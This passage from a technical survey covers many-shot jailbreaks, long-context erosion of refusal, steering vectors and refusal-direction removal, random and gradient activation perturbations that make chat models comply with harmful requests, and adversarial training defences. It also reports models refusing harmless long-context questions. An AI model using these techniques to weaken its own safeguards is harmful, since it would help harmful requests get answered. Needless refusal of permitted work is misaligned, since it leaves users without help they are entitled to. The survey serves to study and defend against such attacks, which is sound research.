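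The laws also differ in the late part of the curve. Once the unwanted answer is nearly certain, a power law with no floor implies that the nth shot adds about α/n to its log-odds. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, the effect per shot declines more slowly than 1/n.

Existing data do not clearly favour one law. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with the power law and two others on seven chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168 of the mean probability, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The Bayesian law extrapolated better on small models that they had trained from scratch on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. This is encouraging for forecasting long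 attacks from short ones, but the artificial data came from a process much like the one the law assumes.

The parameters can also be used to compare models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction-tuned version had lower priors for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but after enough shots the probability of the unsafe task approached its maximum in both. This matches what Anil and colleagues found about the intercept. In the experiments with artificial data, however, enough fine-tuning also changed the probabilities the model assigned within each task, and preference training (which teaches a model to favour one answer over another) altered the curves so much that all four laws fitted less well. A curve fitted before such training may not describe the model afterwards. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, since laws with no Bayesian basis fit just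 as well.

### Short training against long attacks

Generating long attacks for training takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether short ones are enough. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes, strings of tokens that an attacker adds after a harmful request. They concluded that training against suffixes of length about √M protects against suffixes of length M. If attacks become four times as long, training suffixes need to become only twice as long. This result describes proportions, so it doesn't mean that training on 10 tokens makes a model safe against 100.

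The proof is about a much simpler system than a chat model. It has a single layer of attention, without the usual nonlinear steps, and it sees N examples of inputs and outputs that are related linearly. Its task is to predict the output for a new input. The attacker adds M further examples and may shift the input of each by a limited distance, so as to make the prediction as wrong as possible. Training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error for suffixes of one length, M_train. Fu, Ding and colleagues solve this problem exactly and then bound the error when the attacker uses a different length, M_test:

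worst-case error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where d is the number of coordinates in each input and O(·) hides constant factors. Only the last term depends on the suffixes. It contains the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it stays the same when M_test quadruples and M_train doubles. The result assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt and that the attacker's shifts are fairly large, in proportion to √d.

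This implies diminishing returns for the attacker in one sense, because a defender who doubles the training length forces the attacker to quadruple the attack length. But it doesn't imply that each added token has less effect on a given model. With M_train fixed, the last term of the bound grows with the square of the suffix length M_test. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual effect per token could rise, fall or stay constant.

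Fu, Ding and colleagues trained five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For the type of attack used in training, the correlation between success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 in every model. Results were mixed for four other suffix attacks. In Llama-3-8B, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.26, partly because training had already reduced the success rates of some of these attacks almost to zero. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success rates by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks of 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

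These results support training on short suffixes as a practical defence, but they are weak evidence for the square root. The plain ratio M_test / M_train also rises with attack length and falls with training length, so it could correlate with success too. The tested range is also narrow, since a 120-token suffix is about as long as one shot in a many-shot attack. Protection also depended on the kind of attack. Against PAIR, in which another language model writes the adversarial prompt, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

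### Long context without adversarial content

Adding shots also makes the context longer, and length can weaken refusal by itself, so the changes in behaviour that all of these curves show may not come entirely from the adversarial material. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured the effect of length fairly cleanly in one of their control conditions. They placed 100 plainly worded harmful requests in unrelated text from books and counted an answer as safe if it did not fully carry out the request. On average across 15 models, 100% of answers were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

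| Model | Safe at 0 tokens | Safe at 16,000 | Safe at 64,000 | Points lost per 1,000 tokens, 0 to 16,000 | Points lost per 1,000 tokens, 16,000 to 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% | 0.56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

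Harmless text had no measurable effect on some models and a large effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Where it had an effect, most of the loss came early, and each thousand tokens after the first 16,000 caused a much smaller loss. With 100 requests per cell, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Adding text related to the request reduces safety more than adding unrelated text. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. Adding the document lowered the share of safe results from 90% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 74% to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures somewhat exaggerate the drop, because a long-context result counted as safe only if the model answered safely both with the instruction before the document and with it after. In a separate test of length,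 the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew, while GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then barely changed. A rate per thousand words would therefore describe the Llama models reasonably well, but for GPT-4o it would depend mostly on the maximum length tested.

Added context can raise refusal rates in some agents and lower them in others. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper reports the drop inconsistently: the abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, and the results section gives about half the starting value. Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm, because at 200,000 tokens it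 could no longer complete even harmless tasks. A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement either. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's rate of refusing to answer questions with a false premise rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, although the questions weren't requests for anything harmful.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested how length affects many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using contexts of up to about 131,000 tokens made up of 128, 512 or 2,048 shots. Success depended mainly on the total length and much less on the number of shots, which makes tokens a better unit than shots for these models. In most settings, success reached an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, then rose again near the maximum length. A power law like the one Anil and colleagues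 fitted can't describe this pattern, because a power law's slope never changes sign. The average change per token from the early peak to the bottom of the dip would be negative, as if the attack made the model safer.

The content of the shots mattered little. In the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless filler was also effective. But these runs also included a fixed adversarial instruction, so the filler strengthened an existing attack rather than replacing it. Before instruction tuning, harmful shots raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B more than harmless ones did, as the in-context learning account predicts. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful shots and less resistant to harmless ones. A long run of answered questions may teach the model to keep answering, whatever the question.

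Conversations raise a similar problem because they add length and pressure at the same time. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh turn.

To isolate the effect of adversarial content, an experiment needs a control with the same number of harmless tokens in the same position:

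effect of content per token = (behaviour with adversarial text − behaviour with harmless text of equal length) ÷ number of tokens

For the Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested, this figure would be close to zero or negative at many lengths, even though the attack as a whole succeeded. A defence that filters out harmful shots would do little to protect such a model, but a shorter context window might help.

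## How strongly does behaviour respond to changes in activations?

Changing a model's activations directly allows cleaner experiments than adding text does. The researcher can choose the direction and size of the change, however small, and can reverse it to see whether the behaviour moves the other way. One existing score for the response is a rate, but its unit is hard to compare between models.

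### How to build and apply a steering vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied it to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits a model might display. In each question, one answer displays the trait and the other doesn't. The model reads the question twice, followed each time by the letter of a different answer. The two texts differ only in that letter, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of what the question itself contributes. Averaging over the questions gives the steering vector:

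v = average of [ h(question, answer with the trait) − h(question, answer without it) ]

Here h stands for the activations at the answer letter in one layer (one of the network's successive stages of computation). Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters so that the vector would not simply point from "A" to "B".

To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations at the last token:

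new activations = h + m·v

A positive multiplier m should make the trait more likely and a negative one less likely. The best layer was similar across many of the datasets, so the experiments always used layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

### The steerability score

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Tan and colleagues subtract the logit of the answer without the trait from the logit of the answer with it. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it is a log-odds if the model considers no other answers. They average it over the questions at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line is the steerability score. With these multipliers, the formula for the slope reduces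 to

steerability = Σ m·L(m) ÷ 7

where L(m) is the mean logit difference at multiplier m, and 7 is the sum of the squared multipliers. The unit is log-odds per unit of multiplier.

Suppose the mean logit differences are −3.5, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, from the lowest multiplier to the highest. The steerability is 10.5/7, or 1.5. The slope around zero is steeper, at 2, and raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.5 has no effect. Steerability is therefore an average slope over a fixed range of multipliers, which can differ from the slope at zero.

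It also misses any effect that is the same in both directions. If a vector makes a model more compliant by the same amount at −1.5 and at 1.5, the two contributions cancel, and the steerability can be zero even though the vector is dangerous at both settings.

### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely across inputs for every trait they studied. They call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. An average can hide this variation. If half of the inputs have a slope of 2 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 0.5, which is not close to either slope.

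Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. In some datasets, the model was easier to steer towards the trait when the answer showing it was "B", and in others when it was "A", even though the letters were balanced in the training data. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

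Steerability depended mostly on the dataset. Traits that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen as well. Two models are too few to establish how much models differ, but a steerability score may depend more on the trait than on the model, which would make it less useful for ranking models by vulnerability.

Steering vectors built with ordinary prompts also worked less well on average when the prompt included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They transferred best where the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. An attack is meant to change the model's behaviour, so a slope measured on ordinary prompts may not hold during an attack. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, however, adds the effects of context and steering in log-odds.

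### Geometric signs of an unreliable vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets and found two predictors of reliable steering in the activations used to build a steering vector. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual activation differences averaged to create it. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The other is separability, which is how far apart the activations with and without the trait lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

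Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some traits. Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem, since seven styles of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

Directional agreement is also closely related to the length of the vector. If every individual difference d has length 1, and v is their average, then

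average cosine similarity = average of (d·v)/|v| = (v·v)/|v| = |v|

where |v| is the length, or norm, of v. A trait with an agreement of 0.8 then has a vector twice as long as a trait with an agreement of 0.4, so a multiplier of 1 changes the activations by twice as much. Real differences vary in length, so the equality isn't exact. But part of the link between agreement and steering success may exist only because steering along a more consistent trait uses a larger dose.

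### The refusal direction and the side effects of steering

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's activations makes it comply with harmful requests, and that adding the direction makes it refuse (described in Xiong, He and colleagues, *Steering Externalities*, 2026). Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They do this at several layers and keep the candidate direction that best controls refusal on a separate set of prompts.

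A steering vector for another trait may partly point along or against this direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits with no explicit connection to refusal. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, using multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

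That was an extreme case. Averaged over all traits and multipliers, steering changed the same model's attack success rate by 3.3 percentage points on plain requests and by 20.6 points on requests with one of the jailbreaks. Some vectors made models safer, in one case by 50 points. A vector that made one Qwen model more compliant with harmful requests also made it refuse fewer harmless ones.

Li and colleagues summarised each vector's effect as a slope:

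slope = [ attack success rate at m = 1.5 − attack success rate at m = −1.5 ] ÷ 3

Under one type of jailbreak, the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in these slopes in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model. Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction typically shrank the changes in attack success by only 15% to 25%. The overlap is therefore a good marker of a harmful vector but accounts for only a small part of the harm. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

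Xiong and colleagues tested vectors that a developer might use, on three models and 400 harmful requests. One vector, trained only on harmless instructions, encouraged compliance. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 0%, but raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. A second vector encouraged answers in JSON. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and attack success from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON result is better evidence of a side effect, because a compliance vector is supposed to weaken refusal.

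The researchers explain both results with a simple picture. If a model refuses when some score w·h is high enough, then steering changes the score to

w·(h + m·v) = w·h + m·(w·v)

and a vector with negative w·v brings every harmful request closer to the threshold. A jailbreak then has less left to do. An automated attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Steering also changed the model's output probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either a refusal or an answer.

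More recent work suggests that the harmful part of a steering vector is mostly separate from the useful part. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for a direction they could remove from the vector to restore refusal, while limiting both the loss of the intended effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. They tested three traits and seven attack scenarios.

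| Model | Mean attack success, unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed | Steered, learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction reduced attack success much more than removing the standard refusal direction. In the two Qwen models, it brought attack success below the unsteered level, which is possible because the search rewarded extra refusal as well as restored refusal. Averages also understate the danger. In the worst case for Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised attack success from 4.7% to 51.2%. Removing the refusal direction left it at 51.4%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 8.3%. Because a steering vector's intended effect is a poor guide to its effect on refusal, it needs a separate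 slope for each behaviour it might affect.

### Random and chosen directions of the same length

For a small change to the activations, calculus gives the response in any direction:

change in log-odds ≈ m·(g·v) = m·|g|·|v|·cos θ

The gradient g points in the direction in which the log-odds of compliance rise fastest, and θ is the angle between g and v. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±1/√d with any fixed direction. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine is typically about ±1/64. If the response were linear, random vectors would typically have about 1/64 of the effect of a vector of the same length along g, and would strengthen refusal as often as they weakened it.

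In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several families of open models with random vectors. They scaled each vector to between 0.25 and 2 times the average length of the model's activations at the steered layer. Without steering, no model complied with any of the 100 harmful requests. With steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time at a strength of 0.75, and Qwen2.5-7B complied 3.8% of the time at 0.5, averaged over 1,000 random directions. These strengths barely reduced general ability. Part of the rise in compliance is to be expected, because a vector that strengthens refusal can't push compliance below 0%.

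The researchers also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, most tied to a recognisable concept. These directions produced 1 to 4 points more compliance on a single harmful prompt than random directions of equal strength. Of 1,000 such directions in Llama-3.1-8B, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests it would otherwise refuse, but the most potent did so on only 35. The harmful directions had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, so overlap can't fully explain why steering weakens safety.

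Selecting a direction for its effect made a much larger difference in some models than in others. A direction chosen using one harmful request raised Falcon3-7B's compliance on the other 99 requests to 63.4%, compared with 5.7% for random directions. In Llama-3.1-70B, compliance reached 50.4%, about twice the random rate, but in Qwen2.5-32B the chosen direction produced less compliance than random directions.

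In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with the gradient. They tested eight open models in their main experiment, and four reasoning models as well. They added random noise at one layer before the model generated each token, judged whether the model answered any of 100 harmful requests, and repeated this for every layer. In four of the models, they also tried perturbations that followed the gradient towards a harmful answer.

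| Model | Random, most vulnerable layer | Gradient, most vulnerable layer | Random, success at any layer | Gradient, success at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (base) | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

The any-layer columns are less informative, because the attacker gets about 30 attempts at each request. At the most vulnerable layer, the gradient did better in three models out of four. But the gap for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Repeating the random test with three seeds gave 42%, 56% and 65%, so a single random draw is a poor baseline.

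Gu and colleagues use perturbations that are exactly as long as the activations they are added to, though they describe the perturbations as small. They rescale each perturbation to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activations. The squared length of a vector with d coordinates is d × (mean² + standard deviation²), so matching both makes the lengths equal. On the scale that Korznikov and colleagues use, the perturbation's strength is 1.

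The linear formula clearly fails at that length. To raise a model's compliance from 1% to 50%, a random vector must add 4.6 to the log-odds of compliance. Under the formula, the best-chosen vector of the same length would then add about 64 × 4.6, or roughly 290, which is implausible. Large random vectors probably disrupt refusal in some more general way.

Gu and colleagues also found much higher success rates than Korznikov and colleagues did, but they used stronger perturbations on average and reported results for the layer that turned out worst. Their automated judge agreed with human labels on only 79% of a test set. For these reasons, the two sets of percentages shouldn't go into one ranking.

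A well-chosen direction can nearly eliminate refusal. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that one chosen direction cut refusals of harmful requests from about 98% to between 0% and 16% in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The few percent that random directions achieve is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker with access to the activations could do.

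### What counts as one unit

A multiplier of 1 means "add the vector once", and vectors differ in length. The same raw score can therefore describe quite different responses. Consider two invented models with the same steerability of 2:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Length of steering vector | 5 | 20 |
| Average length of activations | 50 | 400 |
| Log-odds per unit of multiplier | 2 | 2 |
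| Log-odds per unit of vector length | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds per average activation length | 20 | 40 |

Model C is four times as responsive as Model D per unit of vector length, but Model D is twice as responsive as Model C when vector length is measured relative to the size of each model's activations. The last row is usually the best basis for comparing models, because the scale of a model's activations is largely arbitrary.

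Gu and colleagues found that unscaled noise had little effect on the fluency of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it raised the perplexity of the answers (a measure of how little probability the model assigns to the text) from 886 to over 620,000. With scaled noise, Llama's perplexity was 702.

Scaling can also reverse a ranking of real models. In the random-direction tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher compliance rate than Qwen2.5-7B, at 4.6% against 3.8%. Dividing each rate by the strength used, 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen, gives 6.1 percentage points per activation length for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. This comparison is rough because it assumes that compliance rises in a straight line from zero.

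The same problem affects Li and colleagues' claim that larger models are more sensitive. In their larger models, the slope of attack success fell faster as overlap with the refusal direction increased. A 0.1 increase in cosine similarity lowered the slope by about 13 points per unit of multiplier in Qwen2.5-7B and by about 19 in Qwen2.5-32B. But Li and Kasneci used half as large a multiplier for Qwen2.5-14B as for Qwen2.5-7B, because its activations were larger at the layer they steered. If the larger models also have longer steering vectors, part of the trend could come from larger changes to their activations.

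Even after dividing by activation length, changes of the same size aren't always comparable. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a change of a given length may be ordinary in one direction and far outside the model's normal range in another. The number of token positions where researchers add the vector also matters. Tan and colleagues steered one position, while Korznikov and colleagues steered nearly all of them. Adding the same vector at 100 positions makes the total change, taken as one long vector, ten times as long as adding it at one. A usable unit has to specify the layer, the positions and the length relative to typical activations.

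### Where the straight line ends

Li and Kasneci trained their method at multipliers of ±0.5, or ±0.25 for the larger Qwen model, because the response is roughly proportional to the multiplier only when the multiplier is small. At larger multipliers, the response can become nonlinear or reverse. In Korznikov and colleagues' single-prompt test, Falcon3-7B's compliance peaked at 3% at a strength of 0.75 and then fell, because its answers became incoherent and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose to 18% at a strength of 2. A slope measured from zero to 2 would make Falcon look safer because its answers were incoherent.

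Theory predicts some of these reversals. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that, as the multiplier grows, the probabilities of some tokens rise and then fall while those of the target tokens are still rising. Steering therefore favours the target over a range of multipliers, before larger ones make the output collapse onto a few tokens.

Experiments have also found other response shapes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared steering across five traits. For two of them, the effect grew smoothly until the output suddenly collapsed. A third trait, eagerness to use tools, got worse at intermediate multipliers and then jumped to a new, stable pattern of behaviour. For the remaining two, steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it.

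The paper argues that coherence depends on a vector's direction as well as its size. It cites two vectors applied at a multiplier of 3, one that left the model's output coherent and one that made it collapse. But the second vector was 2.7 times as long, so size alone could explain the difference.

Pinto proposes reporting the dose at which the effect is halfway between its lower and upper plateaus, rather than the slope of the curve. For Gemma-3-12B, this half-effect dose was 2,320 in ordinary chat and 1,434 when the model worked as an agent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the doses were 33.0 and 20.6. The differences, 886 and 12, can't be compared because their units differ, but in both models the agent dose was about 62% of the chat dose. This ratio cancels the unit, so it works well for comparing one model in two settings, but it can't show which of two models is easier to steer.

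A half-effect dose can be misleading when the fitted curve doesn't match the observed responses. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where its output had broken down. The fitted curve put the agent's half-effect dose 20 units above chat's, but the agent's observed responses crossed the halfway mark about 4 units below chat's. Pinto excluded this result. Pinto also tested at least five random vectors of the same length alongside each steering vector, and capped the dose at the point where the steering vector's results no longer stood out from theirs.

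### Does adversarial training lower the response?

Latent adversarial training is meant to make a model behave well even when its activations are disturbed. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeatedly searched for changes to the activations, within a fixed limit on length, that would make a model give a harmful answer. They then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. In their jailbreak experiments, they changed the activations at four layers, with a separate limit for each.

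The training made ordinary jailbreaks less effective. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks that supply the beginning of the model's answer fell from 49% to 7%, compared with 14% after refusal training alone. For an automated suffix attack, it fell from 20% to 1%, compared with 4% after refusal training alone. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test dropped slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%. This version also included adversarial training on the token embeddings, so the improvement may not be due entirely to training on the deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues measured robustness to prompt attacks and didn't report how the training changed the model's response to activation changes.

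Gu and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained models for 20 steps with random noise added at vulnerable layers, then blended each trained model with its original to preserve general abilities. On held-out cases, the success rate of random perturbations, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours, fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

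Training can therefore lower the response to random perturbations of a given length, though the reduction varies greatly between models. These tests used the same kind of noise as the training, at a single strength. They don't show whether the trained models' behaviour changes less per unit of perturbation or just takes a larger perturbation to start changing. They also don't show whether the models would resist a perturbation whose direction an attacker chose using the gradient.

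## Can tokens and activation changes be put on one scale?

Adding text and changing activations can push a model towards the same unwanted answer, but their effects are usually measured in different units. We can't tell whether 0.1 log-odds per shot is more dangerous than 2 log-odds per unit of steering multiplier unless we know how many shots to count as equal to one unit of steering. Researchers have proposed two scales that would cover both. One counts the bits an attacker controls, and the other adds the log-odds from text to the log-odds from steering.

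### Attack multiplier and attack resistance

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate exactly by changing the activations of a few input tokens. Each trial used a random context and a random string of target tokens. Fort adjusted the activations of the first a tokens, just after the model had turned them into vectors, and counted a success if the model's most likely continuation became the target string. Short targets usually worked and long ones usually failed. The target length at which the success rate fell to 50%, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

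t_max = κ·a

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling the activations of one input token. It was 24.2 for Pythia-70M, the smallest Pythia model tested.

To convert this to bits, suppose that one token's activations consist of d numbers, each stored in p bits. An attacker who can set them freely controls dp bits. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits, so choosing κ of them takes κ·log₂V. The attack resistance χ is the ratio of the two:

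χ = dp / (κ·log₂V)

Pythia-70M has 512 activation dimensions of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Its vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so each output token takes 15.6 bits, and 24.2 output tokens take about 378 bits. The attack resistance is 8,192/378, or about 21.7, which means an attacker must control almost 22 bits of input to determine one bit of output.

| Model | Activation dimensions | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
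|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort hypothesises that models are vulnerable when the attacker controls many more input dimensions than the output has. If so, χ should be about the same in every model, and κ should grow with the number of activation dimensions. The Pythia results fit this fairly well, since χ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. The Phi models fit it less well. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same vocabulary and the same number of parameters and activation dimensions, yet Phi-1's resistance is almost twice as high, so training must matter too.

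Two further tests support the idea of counting dimensions. In one, the attacker could change only a fraction of each token's dimensions, as little as an eighth. In the other, a single change had to work in up to eight contexts, with a different target in each. Halving the number of dimensions the attacker could change, or doubling the number of contexts, halved the length of text the attacker could dictate, as the hypothesis predicts.

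### The same measure for tokens

Attack resistance can also describe attacks that replace input tokens. Fort tested such attacks on Pythia-70M by searching for replacement tokens at the start of a 40-token context. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 input tokens, forcing two took 17, and forcing four took 33. On average, each input token controlled about 0.12 output tokens. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so the attack resistance χ is 1/0.12, or about 8.3.

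Per token, changing activations is about 200 times as powerful as replacing text (24.2 against 0.12). Per bit, replacing text is more efficient, but only by a factor of 2.6. Fort takes this as support for the hypothesis, and the match is surprisingly close for such different attacks. But the factor of 2.6 assumes that all 16 bits of each activation matter, and Fort thinks they very likely don't. If the model effectively uses about 6 of them, the resistance to activation attacks falls to 8.3, the same as for text. The effective precision is unknown, so the size of the remaining gap isn't informative.

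The attack weakens slowly as the changed activations get further from the target. In Pythia-70M, putting up to about 100 random tokens between them had no visible effect. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the context length, to about 8 at 2,000 tokens. By the formula, this drop raises the attack resistance from about 22 to 66, so any single figure for a model should be reported with the distance.

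A more serious problem is that Fort didn't limit the size of the activation change. Slightly nudging a token's activations and completely overwriting them both count as 8,192 bits, so χ doesn't measure the effect per unit of vector length and can't replace a steering slope. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the targets were random strings that no real attacker would want. κ is also only the best result that one search method found, and a better method would raise κ and lower χ without any change to the model.

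### Later measurements in bits

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, came close to replicating these results while studying text compression. They placed one extra vector before a text and adjusted it until the model could reproduce the text. They counted this as success if the model, given the correct preceding tokens, predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

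For strings of random words, one vector controlled 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B. Fort's multipliers for the same models were 70 and 128. In both studies, Pythia-2.8B did worse than Pythia-1.4B despite having more dimensions. The number of tokens grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as t_max = κ·a predicts. In Llama-3.2-1B, one vector held 512 tokens from books and 16 vectors held 7,168.

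However, Fort drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, whereas Kuratov and colleagues drew words from a list of 100,000, so the strings were not quite equivalent. A model often splits a rare word into several tokens, and once it has the first, the rest are easier to guess. Each token in Kuratov and colleagues' text therefore carries fewer than log₂V bits. They also report the information gain, which is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. Dividing dp by the information gain gives a second estimate of attack resistance.

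| Model | Random-text tokens controlled | χ from token count | χ from information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 72 | 14.6 | 26.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 139 | 15.1 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 316 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 792 | 4.9 | 14.4 |

The choice of method changes the result by a factor of two or three. Within the Llama family, two models of very different sizes have almost exactly the same resistance when it is calculated with information gain, which supports Fort's hypothesis. Between families, the hypothesis fails under either method, since the Llama models have at most about half the resistance of the Pythia models. Kuratov and colleagues warn against comparing information gain between models with different vocabularies, but a difference this large in both columns is probably real.

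A low attack resistance doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unsafe, because more capable models will tend to look more vulnerable on this scale. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of each input vector because their pre-training was better. The token version of the measure has a similar problem. If a chat model repeats a 200-token string after a ten-token instruction to do so, 210 input tokens have controlled 200 output tokens, and χ is about 1.05. Pythia-70M's resistance of 8.3 probably reflects its inability to follow such an instruction.

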